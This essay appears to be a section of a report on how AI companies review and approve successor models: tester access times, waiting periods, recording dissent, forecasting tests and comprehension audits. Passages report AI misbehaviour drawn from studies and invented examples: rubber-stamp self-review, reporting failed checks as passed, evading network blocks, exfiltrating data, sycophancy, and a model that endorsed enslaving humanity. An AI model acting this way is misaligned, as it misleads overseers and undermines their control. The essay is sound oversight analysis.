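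Staff at these companies describe a deliberate move away from reading code. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that people were still reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago". These are informal posts rather than measurements, but Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. A company racing its competitors would then have an obvious reason to shorten review.

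None of this measures how carefully people approve a whole model. A code reviewer can read every line of a small change, and colleagues can usually undo it the next day. A release committee relies on tests, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers that nobody can interpret line by line. A reviewer may sensibly approve a small pull request without comment, but it would be odd for a committee to have no comments on a long file about a new flagship model.

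The code studies matter to an approval gate mainly because code produces the evidence the committee reviews. If nobody looked closely at the program that scored a safety test, the committee may spend hours discussing a wrong score.

### How long outside testers get

Outside organisations test some models before release, and their access periods are among the few review times that the public can see. These periods show how many days testers had to produce evidence, but not how long approvers spent considering it. They still limit the review, because approvers can't consider results from tests that there wasn't time to run.

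In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. That comparison is imprecise. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not state how long they had access.

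Miclchen compiled the published testing periods with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, which tests for biological risks; and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Launch | Tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|---|
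| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
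| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 7 days to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time did shrink between two consecutive Opus models. If its eight days with Opus 4.5 were calendar days, they contained six weekdays, so the period halved. CAISI had a week with each. Some reports may count working days and others calendar time. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR three weeks, which may well be the same period, because three weeks contain 15 working days. Many companies disclose no period, so the list may not be representative.

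Apollo Research, another outside tester, received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo's refusal at least left a visible gap in the evidence, whereas a rushed assessment would have looked like any other result.

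The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, gives the same number for substantially novel systems. No evaluation in the table lasted that long. The longest was METR's evaluation of GPT-5, with three weeks of work in the four weeks before release.

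More frequent releases leave less time to review each model. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A review of twenty business days takes 28 calendar days, which is 57% of the 2026 gap but only 16% of the 2023 gap. A company can test one model while it trains the next, so a review can run longer than the gap, but the same experts would have to do about seven reviews a year instead of two.

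### Innocent reasons for shorter reviews

Better tools can save time without making a review worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated pre-checks, in which software verifies properties that need no human judgement. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But recognising a dangerous command is a much narrower task than judging a successor.

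Mitchell and colleagues only partly accept that better tools will fix weak oversight. People rarely study an explanation closely, and it may be wrong or may anchor them before they form their own opinion. The paper cites experienced developers who assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

If tools explain a shorter review, the time saved should come from the tasks the tools took over. The hours people spend on matters of judgement, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, should stay the same or rise. If time falls evenly across every part of the review, reviewers are probably paying less attention. The company should also be able to show that it tested the tool on known failures before it let people stop checking.

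Reviews may also get shorter because each successor differs less from the last. Voss defends the reviewer who approves a colleague's small refactor (reorganising code in a way that should not change its behaviour) with little scrutiny, since this saves scepticism for riskier changes. He also thinks it good practice to merge minor updates automatically when the tests pass.

A company that releases a model every seven weeks may need less time to review each one if each is a smaller step from its predecessor. Frequent releases don't guarantee smaller steps, because development may have sped up as well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An auditor can check the size of a step by comparing the successor's test results, tools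 and access with its predecessor's. Counting changes to the training code would be misleading, because a small change to the code can greatly alter the model's behaviour.

Finally, reviewers may have done the work before the submission. Someone who followed a successor through months of training may need only an afternoon with the final file. Those earlier hours are part of the review, so the company should log them with dates and a note of what the person examined. Otherwise, an auditor has to rely on the company's memory.

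### Minimum waiting periods

A company can prevent rushed verdicts by setting a minimum delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, according to The Straits Times. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he wants Congress to impose such a wait on every frontier company. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

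The delay gives approvers time to review a successor before it can influence its own replacement. Testers get a period that a launch date cannot shorten, and failures that take days to appear have time to emerge. Refusing approval is also easier while no research project depends on the model. A 14-day delay gives testers ten working days, three times what AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 but half of what the European code considers appropriate. A 60-day delay gives them about 43, which is ample by either standard.

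A delay that applies only to public release gives much less protection. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can already pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that storing a powerful model exposes it to theft. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. The US government's voluntary 30-day look at models "before they ship" has the same limitation if companies can use the models freely in the meantime.

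Anthropic's rule goes further, but it still allows some internal use of a successor because alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify. A model that leaks data or sabotages experiments could do so in a safety project too. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody checks whether Anthropic observes the 14 days. This could change, since Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and an assessor with access to the model's usage logs could see when each kind of work began.

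Even a perfectly enforced waiting period does not ensure a careful review. A reviewer who spends two hours on a long file reads the same small part of it whether the verdict comes after two days or ninety. A long wait could even make people less careful if they take the absence of incidents as evidence of safety, because a successor that nobody was allowed to use had little opportunity to cause one.

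The value of a delay depends on what people do during it. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said this freed staff for security and monitoring and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. The number is the company's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were, but an auditor could check the work.

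A waiting rule for an approval gate could require similar proof. The waiting period would begin when the reviewers receive the complete evidence file, and restart if the developers substantially change the model. It would end only when named people have logged enough hours to have read every required part.

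## No recorded dissent

If the approval records for many AI successors show no disagreement, the cases may have been easy, the reviewers may have copied one another or felt pressure to agree, or they may have raised objections that nobody wrote down. Readers can't tell which of these happened from minutes that give only the final vote.

### What to record

Before any discussion, each reviewer should submit a private verdict and an estimate of the chance that the successor is flawed. The log should later include the final vote, every written objection and the answer to each.

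The estimates matter because reviewers can vote yes despite serious doubts. If four reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 2% and a fifth puts it at 30%, they disagree, even if all five vote to approve.

Reviewers' first verdicts should stay sealed until everyone has submitted one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI agents record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This protects them from anchoring, the pull of the first opinion they meet, and leaves a record for later analysis. The same reasoning applies to the opinion of a colleague or a committee's chair. They also suggest short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Reviewers probably thought about the file separately if their answers differ, and probably didn't if they all repeat a phrase from its summary.

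The log should record each objection in the objector's own words, along with what would settle it. Only the objector should be able to mark it as resolved. Anyone else who closes it should log it as "overruled" and give their name.

### Unanimity before and after discussion

It is hard to tell from a unanimous vote after a discussion what the reviewers thought beforehand. The vote would be the same whether one reviewer had explained a test result that worried the others or three had dropped their doubts when the most senior person spoke in favour.

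Unanimous first verdicts are more informative. Suppose that five reviewers each doubt a sound successor 10% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all five approve it is:

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

At least one of them should therefore object to about 41% of sound successors. A single unanimous set of first verdicts is unremarkable, but a long run of them is not. The table gives the chance of such a run for sound successors at different rates of doubt:

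| Each reviewer doubts | 1 successor | 5 successors | 10 successors | 15 successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of sound successors | 59% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 5% of sound successors | 77% | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% of sound successors | 90% | 60% | 36% | 22% |

When five reviewers judge each successor, their first verdicts can reveal a problem sooner than the approval rate, because each successor yields five verdicts but only one approval decision. Long runs without dissent would be even rarer if some successors were flawed, since reviewers should doubt those more often.

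The table's figures hold only if every successor is equally likely to raise doubts, which is unlikely. Suppose 80% of successors are so plainly sound that nobody doubts them, and each reviewer doubts the other 20% half the time. Each reviewer still doubts about 10% of successors, but all five now agree in about 81% of cases, and ten unanimous sets in a row occur about 12% of the time instead of 0.5%. A long run of unanimous sets therefore suggests copying, pressure or a very easy set of cases, and an auditor has to find out which. One way is to have the same reviewers judge old evidence files alone and count how often they have doubts.

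Approval is also stronger evidence when reviewers judge independently. Assume that 10% of submitted successors are flawed, and that each reviewer spots a flaw 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound successor 10% of the time. Five independent reviewers all miss a flaw with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. By Bayes' rule, their unanimous approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.4%. If four of them simply copy the first, the chance falls only to about 6.9%, because the committee has only one independent opinion.

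A majority vote loses much of this information. At least one of the same reviewers objects to 92% of flawed successors, but three or more object to only 32%. Reviewers also object to some sound successors, so at least one objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 20%. That is a good reason to demand a written answer, but probably not to refuse the successor automatically.

### Agreement with a machine's recommendation

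Reviewers can lose their independence without speaking to each other. If the evidence file opens with an AI system's recommendation, they all start from the same opinion. Their agreement may then show only that the recommendation was persuasive.

Ghanem argues that people who read a machine's recommendation before forming a view tend to share its errors. He proposes two measures: the proportion of decisions for which reviewers recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and how often they disagreed with it. He cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people rely less on a machine's wrong answers when they must first commit to their own, and Perry and colleagues, who found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Neither study tested people who approve whole AI models. Ghanem presents his claim that the order matters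 as a hypothesis, which would be wrong if showing the recommendation first made no measurable difference.

The rule takes little enough effort to adopt before that evidence arrives. Suppose an AI system recommends approval for 20 successors. A reviewer approves 16 and refuses four before reading the recommendations, then approves all 20 after reading them. The final record shows complete agreement, and only her first verdicts show that she changed her mind four times to match the AI. Changing her mind was sensible if the recommendation pointed to a test she had missed, but if she can't say what persuaded her, she probably deferred to the AI.

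Chan and colleagues suggest a survey on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, which a company could build into its sign-offs for training runs. Staff tick every description that applies. One option is that "AI made recommendations that were adopted without significant modification", and another is that AI flagged risks that changed the decision. The survey also asks how crucial the AI was and what human oversight there was.

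Reviewers may often adopt the AI's recommendations unchanged because the recommendations are good. This is more worrying if the first verdicts are missing or if staff never report correcting the AI. The paper warns that researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. A company can check their answers by keeping the AI's original draft and comparing it with the memo the reviewers signed.

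A company that adds a second AI reviewer to restore disagreement should test whether it misses the same flaws as the first before counting its approval as an independent verdict. Ghanem cites evidence that language models score their own writing more favourably than people do, and that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Code models that approve their own output

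Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied an extreme case in which a model chose the material for its own further training. They retrained four small code-writing models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), for five rounds each. In every round, the current model wrote programs, a review rule selected 5,000 samples, and the researchers trained the next version on them.

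Some runs had no review. Others used fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiled. In the rest, the model scored its own programs. One version of this self-review ranked programs by how much more likely the model was to label them "good" than "bad" and kept the top quarter.

All of the models got worse under every rule. The results for one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, show why the comparison needs care. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are two sets of programming problems, and the figures give the share of attempts that were correct:

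| After five rounds | Accepted programs that ran | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | not applicable | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| No review | 33.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Compile check | 89.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model's own score | 32.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

By the last round, programs the model had approved were no more likely to run than unreviewed programs. Song and colleagues call this a "rubber-stamp regime", in which the model's acceptance scores rise while its correctness falls. The smallest model showed a similar pattern under a related form of self-review, which selected the programs that were most predictable to the model. The share of programs accepted rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while correctness on MBPP+ fell from 14.3% to 3.2%.

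The paper's mathematical argument is that review changes the training material only if it accepts some programs more readily than others. If the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, the accepted programs have the same distribution as the unreviewed ones. The model's approval is then empty, because training on the accepted programs is equivalent to training without review.

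Self-review still gave the best HumanEval+ result after five rounds for three of the four models. The compile check's 89.8% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that compiles is more likely to run. The study used no human reviewers, and its models were far smaller than those AI companies now submit for approval, so a company can't use it to estimate how often its own AI reviewer will be wrong. But the results are a reason to keep at least one check whose standard stays fixed when the model changes.

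### Objections that never reached the decision-makers

Independent verdicts do not help if the evidence file omits the objections of the people who know the problem best. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had failed in the cold.

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had discussed problems with the joints for years. The night before the Challenger launch, they warned Marshall officials about the cold. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls for a delay.

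Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 °C). Its management then reversed the advice, but its engineers continued to object. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the continuing objections. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is a judgement made in hindsight, but the missing information concerned the part that failed.

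The problem had begun long before that night. The Presidential Commission reports, in its chapter on the history of the joint, that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable, and that as the problems grew, it played them down in briefings and reports to management.

The same thing could happen with an AI successor. A test team recommends against giving the model internet access. After a call with managers, the team's leader changes the recommendation to "ready", and the reviewers receive only the new version. Five careful reviewers could then approve the model independently and in good faith, and the log would show no dissent even though the test team had objected.

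The evidence file should include every version of the recommendation and any objection from the people who did the work. An auditor can check this by asking a sample of testers whether they advised against anything, then looking for that advice in the file the reviewers received.

### Assigned critics

A company with no dissent may want to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a proposal whatever he or she believes. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups in which someone really held the minority view. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions.

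One plausible reason is that people feel less need to answer an argument if they know the speaker is playing a part. They may also feel reassured by having heard the other side, even though nobody has changed their mind. Even so, an earlier review of experiments by Charles Schwenk (1990) found that groups with a devil's advocate generally made better decisions than groups that relied only on an expert's recommendation. Together, the two findings suggest that an assigned critic is better than none, but worse than a colleague who actually disagrees.

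An assigned critic can help an approval review by finding the weakest test in the file or a result that contradicts the summary. But the company should label these objections as assigned in the log and leave them out of any count of disagreement. Otherwise it could meet a target for dissent by assigning people to object.

### Objection channels at AI companies

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets employees use a separate policy to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company applies it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the executive responsible for the policy. It also said Anthropic would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic has since replaced that version and OpenAI is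 rewriting its framework, so these terms may no longer apply.

Anonymous reporting channels mainly serve people who think the company has broken its rules. A reviewer may instead believe that everyone followed the rules but the successor is still too dangerous. That disagreement about judgement belongs in the record of the decision, where the other reviewers can read it before they vote. An anonymous report that arrives a month later may help an investigation, but the successor may already be in use by then.

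Some disagreement becomes public only when people leave. Jan Leike, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed for some time with the company's leadership about its core priorities. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

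These cases show that a company can have serious internal disagreement that outsiders don't see, and that some employees fear the consequences of voicing it under their own names. They are weak evidence about any particular approval. Most employees don't sit on a release committee, and a person may resign over the company's strategy without objecting to a specific model. People who leave also probably differ from those who stay.

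Public criticism is more useful to an auditor when it names a specific decision. If a former employee says she opposed the internal deployment of a model, the auditor can look for her objection in the log. If the log contains it with a reasoned answer, the process recorded her view, even though she did not get her way. If it is missing, she may never have had a chance to object, she may have kept quiet at the time, or someone may have left it out. Legal protection for whistleblowers affects how freely she can help the auditor find out what happened.

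### Objections settled before the vote

Reviewers may have no objections left because the developers have already dealt with them. This is a good way to work, since waiting until the final meeting to mention a serious fault wastes time and makes the fault harder to correct.

The log can show that unanimous approval followed a resolved objection. Suppose that on 3 March a reviewer objects that a test for sabotage covers only short tasks. The developers run a longer version, find two failures and remove one of the model's tools. On 17 March, the reviewer reads the new results and marks the objection as resolved. Three days later, all five reviewers submit private verdicts in favour. The log records the objection and the developers' response, so a reader can easily understand why the reviewers agreed.

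Suppose the log begins on 20 March with five approvals, and the company says the team "sorted everything out beforehand". The auditor should ask for messages or test results from the weeks before. Real objections usually leave traces, such as a repeated test, a changed safeguard or a postponed meeting. If the only traces are corrections to spelling and formatting, the reviewers had contact with the developers but did not challenge them on safety.

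The auditor should also check who closed the earlier objections. A reviewer who objected may have accepted the new evidence, or a manager may have moved her to another project before the vote. The vote could be unanimous in both cases, so the log needs to include everyone who left the review and their opinions when they left.

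## Reviewers who cannot predict the successor's behavior

Reviewers can read the whole evidence file, form independent opinions and record every objection, and still be unable to tell a flawed successor from a sound one. A forecasting test can reveal this. Reviewers predict how the successor will behave, and later results show how accurate they were. Reviewers who can't predict what a model will do don't know what they are approving. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee a good verdict, though, because a reviewer may correctly expect a model to leak data and approve it anyway.

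### A forecasting test

The test has five steps, and their order matters:

1. Someone outside the development team writes yes-or-no questions about the successor that later tests, or a set period of use, will settle.
2. The company records a baseline forecast for each question, on the assumption that the successor will behave like its predecessor.
3. Each reviewer reads the evidence file and privately gives a probability for each question, before anyone on the committee sees the results.
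4. The results arrive, and the author of the questions marks the answers.
5. An auditor scores the reviewers' forecasts and the baseline, and compares them.

If earlier successors gave the same answer as their predecessors on 80% of similar questions, the baseline can assign an 80% probability that the new successor will match its predecessor. A baseline of 0% or 100% would be too crude, since successors sometimes change.

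The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

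A reviewer gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. If she thinks a failure has a 30% chance, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 10% to avoid a fuss.

Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Question | Baseline | Reviewers | Answer | Baseline's squared error | Reviewers' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
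| Will the successor try to get past a network block in 200 sandbox tasks? | 20% | 10% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Will it report a failed check as passed in over 2% of coding tasks? | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Will it delete files outside its assigned folder in 200 tasks? | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Will outside testers defeat its biological safeguards within ten working days? | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
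| Will monitoring catch it sending company data outside in its first 30 days of internal use? | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − (reviewers' Brier score / baseline's Brier score) = 1 − 0.20/0.18 ≈ −0.11

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts no better than the baseline have a skill of 0. These reviewers scored below 0, so they learned nothing usable from the file and would have been more accurate if they had ignored it and assumed that nothing had changed. Optimism may explain the low score. In the table, their forecasts after reading the file were more optimistic than the baseline on every question, and this lowered their score most on the two where the successor misbehaved.

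Reviewers can also forecast the successor's behavior both before and after they read the file. If their score improves from 0.26 to 0.20, they learned something from the file, though less than they could have learned from the predecessor's record alone. If it worsens from 0.17 to 0.20, the file misled them.

Five questions are far too few for a conclusion. In the table, the gap between the two squared errors varies by about 0.1 from question to question. At that level of variation, an average gap of 0.02 would need about 100 independent questions to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At 20 questions per successor, that requires at least five successors, and probably more, because answers about the same model tend to be correlated.

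### Choosing the questions

A question bears on safety if the answer could change the verdict or the safeguards. The test's author can check this by asking the reviewers what they would do if the answer were yes. If they would do nothing differently, the question doesn't belong in the test. Questions about coding scores are easy to write and their answers are often easy to predict, so a company could use them to make its reviewers look good.

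Some safety questions are trivial because everyone correctly puts the probability at 1%. Others, such as "Is the successor aligned?" or "Will it ever cause serious harm?", are unanswerable. A usable question specifies the behavior, the setting, the number of tasks or days, and the record that will determine the answer.

Small tests usually miss rare failures. If a dangerous act occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 200 tasks has only a 2% chance of showing it, while a test of 20,000 has a chance of about 86%. The Brier score also barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 5% when the event doesn't happen. It is better to ask reviewers to forecast behavior across a large number of tasks, or to forecast a milder act that tends to precede the dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) used small tests to predict how often models would misbehave across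 up to a thousand times as many queries.

The predecessor's faults are a good source of questions, because a successor can inherit them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own instructions. The researchers gave it test tasks that led it to add a standing instruction to skip certificate verification, which confirms a website's identity. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean set of tests. A reviewer who knew about the instruction could have predicted the insecure code, but one who saw only that the latest tests were clean would probably have missed it.

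The set should also cover behaviour that the new training might have changed. If the successor and predecessor would answer every question the same way, nobody can do much better than the baseline, so a skill near zero is weak evidence about the reviewers.

If the reviewers refuse a successor, forecasting questions that depend on its use are never answered, so the record leaves out the models that worried the reviewers most. To avoid this, the company can withhold some finished test results until the reviewers have made their forecasts, then show them the results before they vote.

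### How well people predict AI systems

Research gives little reason to assume that experts will make such forecasts well. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2025) that tested predictions of which of two AI research ideas would score better on benchmarks. For ideas from language research, human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, while a specially trained AI system chose correctly 64.4% of the time. Reviewers at a gate should have an easier task, because they have test results for a finished model, while the experts judged ideas from descriptions.

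Experts have also failed to foresee changes in a model's behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humanity. Experts surveyed before publication found this result highly unexpected.

Companies have reported similar surprises after approving a model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the episode, says that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.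 Asking whether the new version would agree with users more often than the old one might have led the company to measure what was bothering those testers. A similar case was OpenAI's long-horizon model, to which the company paused internal access in July 2026.

These cases show that surprises happen but not how often, because companies have little reason to announce that a model behaved as expected. Scoring forecasts against the model's actual behavior would count the correct predictions as well as the surprises.

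The result from Wen and colleagues suggests that AI help might make reviewers' forecasts more accurate. A company could have its reviewers forecast alone first and then with an AI system. If only the assisted forecasts beat the baseline, the AI is supplying the judgement. The assisted forecasts may still be useful, but the committee then needs separate evidence that the AI is reliable, especially if it is the model being replaced and shares the successor's faults.

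### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Forecasts test what reviewers expect a model to do. One can also ask whether people understand the work well enough to oversee it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the minimum understanding needed for a given role the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people still approve what an AI system produces but can no longer judge it, which the paper calls "Empty Oversight".

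The threshold combines three abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. Verification means finding a contradiction or an unsupported step in a fluent answer. Reconstruction means rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure without the AI's summary. Boundary awareness means noticing that evidence is missing or that the risk is too high, and stopping.

A reviewer at an approval gate could show verification by noticing that an appendix lists two cases of sabotage when the summary reports none. She could show reconstruction by using the raw results to explain why the developers concluded that the model passed the sabotage test. She could show boundary awareness by refusing to approve internet access for a model that nobody had tested with it.

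Lin and colleagues want people to demonstrate these abilities without AI help, because assisted answers don't show whether someone could cope if the AI were wrong or unavailable. For software engineers, they suggest exercises such as diagnosing a bug that an examiner has inserted. They expect understanding to erode gradually, unnoticed while the AI works well and tests pass. Oversight would then fail suddenly, when something unusual happens and people can't work out which assumption failed. A more accurate AI could make this worse, since people would get less practice at finding its errors.

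The paper argues for a position but does not measure where the threshold lies or whether oversight collapses at a single point. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) notes that how much understanding is adequate depends on the person, the object and the purpose, so no single level would suit everyone. A committee member may not need to know how a training program allocates memory, but the engineer who changed that part does. A company would have to write down what each role must be able to explain before it could test anyone.

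### Understanding after working with AI

The demand for unaided tests has some experimental support. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined whether developers who use an AI assistant understand the code they produce. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the researchers recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All the engineers built two features with Trio, but only a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, which could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

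The group with AI averaged 50%, and the group without it averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants who relied on it heavily to write or debug code averaged less than 40%. Twelve others, who used it to understand the code or the concepts behind it, averaged 65% or more. Two of these had let the AI write the code, much as the heaviest users did, but then asked it follow-up questions. An auditor who saw only the finished programs could not have told these two apart from people who had learned much less. The researchers sorted participants into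 these groups afterwards, so the more careful users may have been better programmers to begin with.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Programmers with the same AI-assisted output can differ in the skill they have acquired, and evaluations that prohibit AI appear to reveal the difference. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. Their skill depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

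Good work done with AI is poor evidence that the person responsible understands it, and this applies to a release committee too. But it would be a mistake to apply these numbers to the committee. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that the studies able to identify such effects are small and specific to their settings. Shen and Tamkin tested mostly junior engineers minutes after they first used a library, whereas release reviewers are likely to be experienced people judging familiar kinds of evidence.

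### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a threshold with unaided checks into a procedure that can stop a release. In their comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence, independent auditors question the people responsible for a contribution. A contribution is a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusion. It may include hundreds of runs by AI agents, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it.

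The auditors choose contributions partly at random and partly because of warning signs such as little human review. If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, it takes 45 audits. These numbers assume that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If auditors miss half of these cases, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and they need 45 audits instead of 22.

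The auditors first study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the contributors. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and question the contributors for perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say so if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the audit is about what they understood when they approved it. The required depth varies with the topic:

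| Required understanding | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, root causes of its behaviour |

At least one contributor must be able to answer questions on each important topic, but no single person has to know everything. The auditors follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team explains its architecture well and fails only on a follow-up question.

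The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass gives the team a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. A failure pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. A team that doesn't attend its meeting in time faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, and managers are not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

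Bodkin and colleagues admit that nobody has tried the method in practice and that the grading rules are immature. Auditors may lack expertise, or may avoid bad findings if they depend on the company for money or access. Companies might also weaken the audits under competitive pressure. The paper proposes a three-month pilot with at least two auditors and 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time. If the auditors found no gaps, the pilot would not show whether the staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy. The pilot could check for this by including some contributions that their supposed owners had never studied and seeing whether the auditors noticed.

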